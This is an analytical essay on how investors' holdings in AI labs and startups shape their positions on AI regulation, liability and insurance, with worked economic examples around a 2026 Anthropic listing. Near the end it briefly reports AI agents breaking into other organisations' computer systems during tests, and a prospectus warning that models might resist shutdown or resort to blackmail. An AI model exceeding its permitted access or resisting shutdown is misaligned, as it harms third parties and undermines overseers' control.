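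Andreessen Horowitz set out what it wanted from Congress in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), before any of these proposals appeared. The firm called for a national transparency standard and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. It wanted the federal government to lead on AI development and the states to police harmful uses. The July version of the FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in much the same way and places light transparency duties on small developers.

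The firm would have more reason to object to the rest of the Act. A startup that raises a few billion dollars to compete with the leading labs could face audits before it had much revenue. A privately held large developer would also have to name any fund that owned 5% or more of it in its government filing, whereas a listed company such as Anthropic would have to name only owners of 50% or more. Trahan's November version would remove the national uniformity that might have made these requirements acceptable to the firm.

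*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined package might reach the House floor in December. By 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Democratic majorities are at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill there, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

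## Investors who own shares in the labs they criticise

Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir and founded the venture firm 8VC, told an audience in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026 that he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic. He also said that what Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing was "very dangerous". He objected that people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI were paying outside groups to campaign for stronger regulation, which he thought would let a few leading companies shape the rules and entrench themselves as an "oligopoly". CNA's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*, which carries the Reuters report, describes him as a small investor in Anthropic.

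If Lonsdale is right about the rules, they would make his Anthropic shares more valuable, so he was arguing against one of his own financial interests. But the stake is small, and the rules would presumably hurt most of his other companies. The heads of the labs had also called that month for slower development of the most advanced models. If a slowdown reduced Anthropic's profits, opposing it would protect his shares.

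Lonsdale's warning fits some proposals better than others. State laws that exempt nearly every startup cannot do much to entrench anyone, but an industry-wide slowdown might. He also simplified OpenAI's position, since its president had helped fund the super PAC network that wants light regulation. Money may not be the main influence on him. He has backed defence companies such as Anduril, and CNA reports that people had mentioned him as a candidate for a senior post at the Pentagon, which had banned Anthropic's products in February.

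### What Andreessen Horowitz owns

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in companies on nearly every side of the dispute. In its August 2024 letter about SB 1047, it said its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, including developers of open-source models.

Andreessen Horowitz also owns shares in frontier labs. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI completes $300 million funding at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation* (Dixit, 2023) relays a TechCrunch report that the firm bought shares in an OpenAI sale in April 2023. *OpenAI's Recent Share Sale For Employees Was 65% Larger Than Previously Reported* (Mohamed, 2023), a short summary of a Business Insider article, puts the sale at $495 million. Several firms took part, so Andreessen Horowitz must have spent less than that. In May 2024 it also joined a $6 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI.

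Andreessen Horowitz's best-known holding among open-weight developers is the French company Mistral, in which it led an investment of about €385 million in December 2023.

The firm's largest recent gains came from companies that build on or resell other companies' models. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, for $60 billion in stock in 2026, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, for around $8 billion. Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z’s Megafund Model* values the firm's stakes in the two companies at more than $8 billion, on investments of about $320 million. If the firm's managers take the usual fifth of the profit, they would receive roughly $1.5 billion. They probably needed a success like this, because most of the funds the firm raised after 2016 had returned little cash to their limited partners by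 the end of 2024.

Cursor also shows how quickly an investor's interests can change. In March 2026 it released a model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that Cursor's model nearly matched the best available at an eighth of the price. As an investor in Cursor, Andreessen Horowitz then had a direct interest in the supply of open weights, including Chinese ones. Then SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor with its own shares. Andreessen Horowitz's stake in a customer of the labs became a stake in the owner of one, at least until it sells.

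Andreessen Horowitz calculates that companies it has invested in generated $26.5 billion in revenue, about two-thirds of the total for the top 50 private AI companies, according to MPost's *a16z 'State Of Markets' Report* (2026). This counts all of a company's revenue even if the firm owns only 1% of it, and OpenAI probably accounts for a large part of the $26.5 billion. The figure is therefore a poor guide to which companies matter most to the firm's returns.

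### Andreessen's seat on Meta's board

Marc Andreessen joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2008. He was still a director in 2023, when he wrote that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, and in 2024, when Meta and his firm both criticised SB 1047. Meta pays its outside directors partly in shares, and they have a legal duty to act in the company's interest.

Meta published open-weight models, so his demand suited both Meta and the startups his firm had backed. His board seat therefore gave him a second financial reason to make it.

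Andreessen's seat on Meta's board fits poorly with his campaign for "Little Tech", because Meta is one of the largest technology companies in the world. A director who thought only of Meta's profits would not have campaigned to help its future competitors. But he would have wanted regulators to let big companies buy startups, as Andreessen and Horowitz did in their 2024 agenda. Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought Instagram and WhatsApp while Andreessen was on its board.

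### The argument with Vinod Khosla

Vinod Khosla's venture firm, Khosla Ventures, invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, twice as much as any first investment he had made before. Joaquin (2024), in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, quotes him as saying that he wrote to his limited partners to apologise and told them the investment was risky and made no sense, but he would make it anyway.

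Khosla and Andreessen argued in public in March 2024, days after Musk sued OpenAI for allegedly breaching its founding agreement. Khosla posted a message supporting OpenAI and Sam Altman, and Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla replied, "would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He thought AI mattered even more to national security than that secret wartime programme, which built the first atomic bombs.

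For the sake of argument, Andreessen took the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project literally. The project had armed guards, background checks and constant surveillance, whereas he compared security at the AI labs to Swiss cheese. He said China could bribe a lab's cleaners to plug memory sticks into laptops, and he assumed that China already received "nightly downloads" of American research. He then called the comparison absurd, saying that AI is mathematics and not a nuclear weapon.

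His point about security was good, and Khosla accepted it, replying that the government should both provide and require protection for the most advanced AI. But weak security is at least as much a reason to improve security as to publish the models, since publishing a model gives it to everyone, not only to whoever would have stolen it. Khosla's comparison with the atomic bomb was also weak. Atomic bombs have hardly any peaceful use, but people use AI models mostly for harmless work, so keeping a model secret prevents much more harmless use.

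Andreessen was right that Khosla had been lobbying. Khosla told Joaquin that he had been pressing for a ban on releasing state-of-the-art models openly, and had spoken to senators, the CIA and a national security adviser. But the ban he wanted was narrower than Andreessen's phrase suggests. In *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact* (Albergotti, 2024), he says twice that it should cover only state-of-the-art models.

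In the same interview he doubts that governments can regulate AI in general, since they cannot afford the best engineers or change policy every six months. An investor who owned part of a closed lab and cared only about money would want much the same policies: a ban on free substitutes for the lab's best product, and little other regulation. Compulsory security is an exception because it would cost OpenAI money, although Khosla wanted the government to help.

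Khosla also told Joaquin that he would prefer China to publish its research and America not to. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 was a small example of how America might benefit from that. The same example suggests that a ban on American open models would have done less to keep OpenAI's prices up in 2026 than in 2024, because by 2026 startups had a cheap Chinese alternative. Such a ban would also have made those startups more dependent on China, which Khosla presumably did not want.

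### Which came first, the view or the shares?

Khosla Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz both bought OpenAI shares in the 2023 sale, according to Mohamed. Unless one of the firms had sold its shares by March 2024, both owned part of the same closed lab when Khosla and Andreessen argued about open models that month, so a stake in OpenAI cannot by itself explain their disagreement. The firms' other investments might explain it, since Andreessen Horowitz had just invested heavily in Mistral.

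| Investor | Holding or role | Since | View | Would the view help the holding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla | OpenAI shares | 2019 | Ban open release of state-of-the-art models; lobbying from about 2022 | Yes |
| Andreessen | Director of Meta | 2008 | No barriers to open-source AI; June 2023 | Yes, while Meta publishes its models |
| Andreessen | OpenAI shares, through his firm | April 2023 | Same | No |
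| Andreessen | Mistral shares, through his firm | December 2023 | Same | Yes, but the view came first |
| Lonsdale | Anthropic shares | By September 2026 | Labs' rules would create an oligopoly | No, if he is right about the rules |

Khosla invested about three years before he lobbied, so the investment could have shaped his view. He called his position on AI unusual for him, and it departed from his record. Sun had promoted open-source software under him, and he had backed GitLab, a company built on it. He may have changed his mind because he had so much at stake in a closed lab, or equally because the models became far more capable between 2019 and 2022, which also made his shares valuable. Both explanations fit the timing, and his public statements don't show which is right.

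The order of events is more favourable to Andreessen. He published his essay about a government-protected cartel of AI companies about six weeks after news broke that his firm had bought shares in OpenAI, the most obvious candidate to belong to such a cartel. His firm invested in Mistral six months after the essay. Someone who believes open models will succeed would want to own shares in a company that makes them, so his view may well have led to the Mistral investment.

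His liking for open code could be older still. Netscape, the browser company he co-founded, announced in January 1998 that it would publish its source code. But Netscape was losing to Microsoft, which was giving away a competing browser, so even this early case is consistent with a company publishing its product because it can no longer charge for it.

His firm also defends openness on grounds that do not depend on its portfolio. Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* makes the familiar points about prices and competition, but it also argues, much as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did against SB 1047, that outsiders can find flaws in what they can inspect. This argument applies less well to AI than to ordinary software, because nobody can read a model's billions of weights line by line. Researchers who have the weights can still run tests that a closed lab might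 not allow.

### A fund with a fifth of its value in a lab

Suppose a venture fund has $200 million in a frontier lab and $800 million in startups that build on other companies' models. A new rule limits open weights, and the lab's value rises by 10%, which gains the fund $20 million. The fund still loses overall if the startups fall by more than 2.5% because the models they use become more expensive. A 5% fall would leave it $20 million worse off.

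More generally, if *s* is the share of the fund's value in the lab and *g* is the lab's percentage gain:

*break-even fall in the startups = g × s ÷ (1 − s)*

| Share of the fund in the lab | Fall in the startups that cancels a 10% gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% |

A fund with a small stake in a lab, as Lonsdale's probably is, still has the interests of a startup investor, but a fund with half its value in a lab would accept quite serious damage to its startups.

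The percentage of a fund's value held in a lab can change a great deal without the fund buying or selling anything. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market article, lists the split-adjusted price investors paid for Anthropic shares as $3.00 in early 2024 and $83 at the company's stock-market listing in November 2026. A fund that put 2% of its money into Anthropic at the earlier price, and doubled its money on the rest, would have had about 22% of its value in Anthropic by the listing. Its managers might have been indifferent to the labs' fortunes at first but cared a lot about them by then.

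Lab shares can also serve as insurance. An investor who expects regulation to create an oligopoly has good reason to own part of it, since the shares would pay out if he lost the political argument. In the example, the 20% stake exactly covers a 2.5% loss on the startups. If Lonsdale owns lab shares for this reason, his two statements in Austin would be consistent, and he could sincerely oppose regulation even though his shares would gain from it.

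A firm with several funds is harder to analyse. Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $15 billion in January 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Andreessen Horowitz’s massive funding round signals a shift* (2026). Nearly half went to a growth fund for mature companies, while two funds that invest in AI applications and infrastructure received $1.7 billion each. Managers typically earn carried interest on the fund they work for. If the growth fund held shares in the lab and the application fund held shares in the startups, a limit on open weights could make one group of partners richer and the other poorer. The firm's public position would then depend partly on which group had more influence.

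### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and its seven founders sold about 980 million shares at $83, and Anthropic arranged to sell another $26 billion of stock privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107 billion, a record for a listing. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day.

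Before then, if a new law changed Anthropic's value, the gain or loss fell to its founders, its staff and a fairly small group of investors. The major investors included the venture firms Spark Capital and Lightspeed, as well as Google and Amazon, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*. Pension funds and endowments also had some exposure as limited partners in those venture firms.

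The early investors have made large gains, but most have had to wait to sell. Those who bought before the listing paid an average of $11.49 a share, and the first of them paid 26 cents. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that investors who own less than 0.5% of the company can start selling on 15 December. The founders must keep most of their stock for a year, and larger investors face restrictions of up to a year. Employees and directors other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day.

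At a company value of $1.5 trillion, 0.5% is worth $7.5 billion, so a small investor such as Lonsdale is surely below the limit. Until he sells, he benefits from a high share price, so he has a reason to care about any law that buyers of the shares expect. After he sells, a law that ruined Anthropic or doubled its profits would not affect him financially. A venture fund can also give the shares to its limited partners instead of selling them, in which case the partners take on the risk and the managers keep their carried interest.

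Share sales offer a fairly good test of motive. If investors' views follow their holdings, those who sell should become more hostile to rules that protect the leading labs, because only their startups will still be at stake. An investor who sells a large holding and says the same things in 2027 as in 2026 is more likely to have meant them.

Many of the new owners will not have chosen Anthropic, because index funds buy every share in a published list, regardless of the risk warnings in a company's prospectus. These funds may take up to 30% of the shares offered by the end of the year, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Much of their money is retirement savings. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) adds that people can be exposed to the risks of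 an AI downturn without owning AI shares.

Savers in a broad index fund have different interests from people who bought only Anthropic. If Anthropic makes up 2% of a saver's portfolio, a 0.2% fall in everything else cancels a 10% rise in its shares. A rule that enriched Anthropic by raising the price of AI for other companies could easily leave that saver poorer. But someone who put a large part of their savings into Anthropic at $83, and saw the price fall as low as $80 five days later, would welcome almost any protection from competitors. Some investors already doubt that the company can withstand cheaper open-source rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Unlike in 2023, some ordinary shareholders now have a reason to support limits on open weights.

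Anthropic's founders together own about 10% of the company and have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. At the offer price their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion, so they would keep about $30 billion and give away $120 billion. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a favourable law, although $30 billion is still a considerable incentive. Any charity hoping for some of the $120 billion also benefits when Anthropic's share price rises. If those charities include groups that campaign for AI regulation, Lonsdale's complaint will be stronger.

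The listing also gives outsiders a daily share price they can use to study these incentives. When Congress votes on a bill, economists can compare the change in Anthropic's shares with the change in the whole market to estimate what investors think the bill is worth to the company. A 1% change is about $15 billion, enough to cover compliance costs of $20 million a year for 750 years. If a bill moves the price noticeably, investors must therefore expect it to affect competition, liability or the pace of development, as well as compliance costs. But Anthropic's shares have so far been too volatile for this method to work well. On their first day, they fell 13% between the opening and the close.

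## What an AI catastrophe would cost an investor

If an AI system caused a catastrophe, its investors would suffer along with everyone else. This is one reason to trust investors on AI safety, since they would presumably not fund something that might kill them.

In an AI catastrophe, an investor could lose the money they put into a lab, the rest of their wealth, or their life. If an accident ruined only that lab, they would lose just their investment in it. If it damaged the whole economy, they would also lose part of their other wealth. Only a much worse catastrophe would be likely to kill them. How much each possible loss deters an investor depends on the law, what else they own, and how likely they think the catastrophe is.

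### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a lab with $100 billion in assets caused $1 trillion of damage, its shares would become worthless, but its shareholders would not have to pay the other $900 billion. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams calls this a privilege that the state grants on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm companies do. The privilege is useful because few people would buy shares in an airline if they could lose their homes over a crash.

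A company is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay all the damages a court might award against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm as if it did $30,000, because they cannot lose more than that. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, and then spend too little on making it safe.

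Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the company to minimise *x + p(x)h*. If the company has to pay for every accident it causes but its assets *y* are smaller than *h*, it will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead, so it will usually spend less on precautions than society wants.

The liability rule also affects whether a lab takes precautions. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $400 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth its cost because it prevents $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the lab pays for any harm it causes, but a lab with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that. The precaution would save it only $250 million in expected losses, so it would not take it. Under a negligence rule, a lab that has taken reasonable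 care pays nothing. Taking the precaution would then remove the lab's entire expected loss of $500 million, so the lab would take it.

If the lab had only $10 billion in assets, the precaution would save it $100 million under the negligence rule, so the lab would not buy it. Similarly, Shavell's general result is that a negligence rule can lead a company to take adequate precautions even if it could not pay for all the harm, but not if it could pay for very little of it.

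A startup with $50 million has less to lose from a catastrophe than a larger company, so the threat of lawsuits does less to make it careful. This weakens the case for laws that exempt small developers. The exemptions are still sensible as long as small companies cannot build anything very dangerous, which was also the condition behind Altman's promise to leave them alone.

Some of Shavell's remedies would favour established labs. The state could require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets before it does anything risky. This would exclude companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case, and in AI it would exclude startups. The state could also regulate safety directly, which works only as well as the regulator understands the risk, or make insurance compulsory. Insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise, the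 company may become less careful, because someone else will pay.

### A one in a thousand chance of $1 trillion in harm

Suppose a lab has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion. A venture fund with $1 billion at stake in the lab has an expected loss of $1 million, a thousandth as much. If the fund's managers put up 1.5% of its money, their own expected loss is $15,000, plus a tiny chance of losing the carried interest they hoped to earn.

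Now suppose the fund owns 1% of the lab, which is therefore worth $100 billion, and a $200 million precaution would eliminate the risk. Society would gain $1 billion for $200 million. The fund would pay $2 million of that and save $1 million, so it should vote against the precaution if it cares only about money. The same is true of every other shareholder, because the shareholders together would pay $200 million to save $100 million.

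The result changes if the lab is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed. An accident that destroyed the company would then cost its shareholders more than it cost the victims. Avoiding a 0.1% chance of that accident would be worth $1.5 billion to the shareholders, so they would want the precaution. The owners of a cheap startup don't have this reason to be careful.

However, some accidents would cause far more than $1 trillion in harm. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, where government agencies value a life at about $10 million. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed as many Americans would cause about $13 trillion in harm in the United States alone, almost nine times Anthropic's value at its listing.

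### Could the labs or their insurers pay?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many startups would probably go bankrupt, though Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might survive by raising more money.

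Those figures are out of date for the leading labs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could easily pay $20 billion but not $1 trillion.

Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, because Shavell's model counts only a company's current assets and leaves out future profits and everything people value besides money. He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more blame on other things, such as the race for customers, overconfident founders, and rivals benefiting from a lab's safety research without paying for it. His view seems right about the founders, but less obviously right about a fund that holds a lab's shares for their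 financial return.

Trout's remedy is to require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes. He works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so an accident that did $1 trillion of harm would use up nearly all of it.

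Labs also have little reason to buy so much insurance voluntarily. At a fair price, $1 trillion of cover against a 0.1% annual risk would cost $1 billion a year. For a lab with $131 billion to lose, about 87% of that premium would cover damages it could not pay itself.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a compromise based on the nuclear industry. AI developers would pay for catastrophes whether or not they were careless, but only up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what labs pay, so a legal limit well above their assets, backed by insurance, would make them pay more. But the cost of insurance could favour the largest labs. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover against a 0.1% risk is $20 million a year, the same amount that closed the startup in the first section's example.

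### Why pension funds have more to lose

A venture fund that has invested in a lab loses its stake if the lab collapses. A pension fund that invests across the economy may lose much more on its other investments, because a serious cyberattack or pandemic would hurt companies that had nothing to do with AI.

Suppose a lab could raise its value by 10% by skipping a precaution, but doing so would create a 1% chance of an accident that would wipe out the lab and cut the value of everything else by 30%. The table compares the effect on a venture fund's $1 billion stake in the lab with the effect on a $100 billion pension fund that has 2% of its money in the lab.

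| | Venture fund's stake | Pension fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the lab | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Money in everything else | Not counted | $98 billion |
| Gain from skipping the precaution | $100 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss from the accident | $10 million | $314 million |

The venture fund should want the lab to skip the precaution, while the pension fund should want the lab to take it. The pension fund would be indifferent if the accident cut the value of its other investments by only about 18%. Even then, it would have far more reason to worry than the venture fund, whose managers earn their profit share on the lab, not the rest of the economy.

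Pension funds have the broadest exposure to a catastrophe, but they are also limited partners in venture funds, where managers with much narrower exposure choose the investments.

The article in Common Dreams argues that pension and index funds will have the opposite effect. Once tens of millions of households own shares in Anthropic through these funds, it predicts, they will fight any attempt to slow AI down. That is possible, since savers can see their gains from a lab's shares but not a small chance of disaster. On the figures above, though, fighting such attempts would go against most savers' financial interests.

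### The investor's own life

Money stops mattering if a catastrophe kills everyone. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically. An investor who fears extinction therefore gains nothing financially by selling a lab's shares for cash, so the share price is unlikely to reflect the danger. Only fear of death or concern for other people could deter such an investor from investing.

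By Jones's figures, an average American should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying. People generally value their lives more as they get richer, because another million dollars improves their lives less and they have more to lose. The $100,000 figure is therefore probably too low for a fund manager weighing the same risk against an expected $20 million from an investment.

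*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents a simple model of this trade-off for society as a whole. In the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries some risk each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. At a 1% annual risk, another year of AI therefore adds 10% to consumption and brings an expected loss equivalent to 6%, so society should continue. The value of life rises relative to consumption as people get richer, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is already 12%, so society should stop at once.

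How long it should continue at 1% depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and when it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Risk aversion | How long to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk accepted |
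|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | Stop at once | None | None |

Jones says the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so no one can use the table to decide what to do. But it shows how two people who weigh lives and money the same way could still disagree completely if one thinks the risk is 1% a year and the other thinks it is 2%. An investor and a safety researcher could easily differ by that much without money biasing either of them. Jones also found that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI makes people live longer, which gives some support to Andreessen's argument that people will die if AI is delayed.

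The same formulas can give the largest risk of death that one person should accept in exchange for doubling their consumption for life.

| Person's consumption | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average American | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 100 times the average | 6.1% | 0.07% |

If risk aversion is 2, a rich investor should refuse even a 0.1% risk of death in exchange for doubling an already large income, because they would be risking a life of luxury for money that would add little to it. This supports the claim that investors would not back something that could kill them.

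The investor's decision hardly changes the risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If she refuses to fund a lab, another investor will probably take her place, and if the lab closes, its competitors will continue. Her refusal might reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, far less than the 0.07% she would accept to double her consumption, so she can fear AI and still invest in it. Even if her refusal would save many lives on average, a purely selfish calculation would count only her own life among about eight billion.

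An investor who thinks AI is safe has even less reason not to invest. Andreessen, who claims that AI will not want to kill anyone, can invest without thinking that he is risking his life. Investing in AI is poor evidence that someone thinks it is safe, since people who think it is dangerous may also invest.

In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. His estimate covered severe misuse and the destabilising of society as well as extinction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. That conclusion would follow if staying private would have made the world much safer. But if Amodei expected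 less careful companies to take Anthropic's place, he could sincerely fear AI and still list the company, although this reasoning is also very convenient for someone who wants to build a valuable company.

A law that binds every lab differs from one investor's refusal to invest, because competitors cannot simply carry on. Suppose a law would reduce the investor's risk of death from 10% to 9%, and her donations and lobbying could make it ten percentage points more likely to pass. Supporting it would reduce her risk by 0.1 percentage points, a hundred times as much as refusing to invest. She should not accept that much added risk even to double her income. A selfish investor who believed in the danger would therefore have a much better reason to support such a law than to give up her shares. If she fights it instead, she probably thinks the danger is small or the law would not reduce it.

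Jones makes a similar case for safety spending in a later paper. In most of the scenarios he examined, it would be worth spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce the risk from AI, even if people cared nothing for future generations. For the United States, that is about $850 per person a year. One person's $850 would barely reduce the risk, so the spending is worthwhile only if everyone contributes.

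### What smaller accidents cost

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. No one died, but the labs and the authorities reacted within weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and outside security tests. In September a senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and the company called for mandatory national rules. Later that month OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models after another incident, and Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved a planned release.

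An official also confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was investigating the industry. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its first incident, so the accidents did not cause all the scrutiny that followed.

These costs are much smaller than those of a catastrophe, but much more likely. In the earlier examples, a lab that takes in $40 billion a year, half of it from its most advanced models, would lose about $1.1 billion in sales from a suspension of nearly three weeks. If the chance of this were 10% a year, the lab's expected loss would be $110 million a year. A 0.1% chance of losing a company worth $100 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. A lab that cared only about money would therefore put about as much effort into avoiding embarrassing accidents as into avoiding its own destruction.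 Some precautions, such as closely monitoring what agents do, would help with both, but others, such as protection against a biological attack, might do nothing to prevent the common accidents.

Pauses are also expensive because labs commit to paying for computing power years ahead. Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion over about a decade, roughly 80% of it under contracts it could not cancel. Those contracts come to about $800 million a week if the payments are even. thezvi puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. A lab that paused training could use some of the computers to serve customers, so it would not waste the whole amount. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that much of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed, and that slower growth could strain its finances, according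 to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

An accident at one lab can also hurt the others. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear plant accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation. If an accident took $100 billion off the combined value of five equally large labs, the one responsible would bear only $20 billion of the loss. Each lab would therefore be less careful than the group would like and would have a reason to want rules for the others.

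Venture investors have a financial reason to support some regulation of labs. Even a fund that owns only startups could lose money if an accident at a lab led to a hasty law that covered everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident followed by a law that would cost the fund $500 million. A modest law that halved that chance would reduce the fund's expected loss by $25 million. If the modest law exempted startups and open-weight models, it would cost the fund very little, so a fund that expected it to work should support it.

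So far, the accidents seem to have cost shareholders little. Anthropic disclosed its first breaches at the end of July and completed the largest stock-market listing on record in November.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, Boston 25 News reports. It warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. It also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and might improve faster than the company could test them.

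It is hard to tell from the prospectus how much Anthropic fears its own products, because companies routinely list every risk they can think of, since warned shareholders find it harder to sue. thezvi thought the prospectus played the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most safety problems as ordinary business problems. He also read it as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The company then delayed its next model on its own in November, so it was willing to do a little more than he expected.

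A prospectus discloses risks to potential shareholders. Other people also bear the risk of an AI catastrophe, though they didn't choose it and don't share in the profits.

### The Illinois liability bills

In spring 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have further reduced what a lab could lose. Under SB 3444, a developer would not have been liable for very large harms, such as 100 or more serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that OpenAI supported the bill. In its statement, the company talked about transparency and consistent state rules but did not mention the liability protection.

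Anthropic opposed the bill in that form, saying that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which required independent audits and incident reports.

In the earlier example, a lab with $50 billion bought a $400 million precaution because a court might otherwise have found it negligent. Under SB 3444, the lab would have owed no damages for ordinary negligence, so it would have had no legal reason to buy the precaution unless skipping it was reckless. The bill would have removed this incentive for the most harmful accidents.

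Both labs would have saved money if the bill had passed, so OpenAI's position fits its financial interests better than Anthropic's does. Anthropic may have expected to gain more from looking responsible, especially if it thought the bill would fail anyway. But Anthropic took the same view of liability in November, when Amodei wrote that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

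Both companies supported SB 315, the audit law that Illinois eventually passed. The law does not give victims a new right to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, so they have to rely on existing law. The largest fine is $3 million per violation, about 0.002% of the money Anthropic had in June. If the law makes labs more careful, the audits will probably be the reason.

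### Founders have the same limit

Limited liability protects a lab's founders as shareholders, just as it protects a venture fund. Anthropic's founders could lose their nearly $150 billion of shares in a catastrophe, but owning those shares would not make them liable for the rest of the harm. Most of their wealth is presumably in the company, so they would lose a larger fraction of it than a diversified investor would. That difference will shrink as they sell or give away shares.

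Founders also have far more control. thezvi explains that a special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while most outside investors can do little except sell. Control matters for another of Shavell's remedies, making people connected to a company pay when the company can't. This works best on people who have their own money to lose and can control what the company does. Founders meet both conditions, while a pension fund with a small stake meets only the first.

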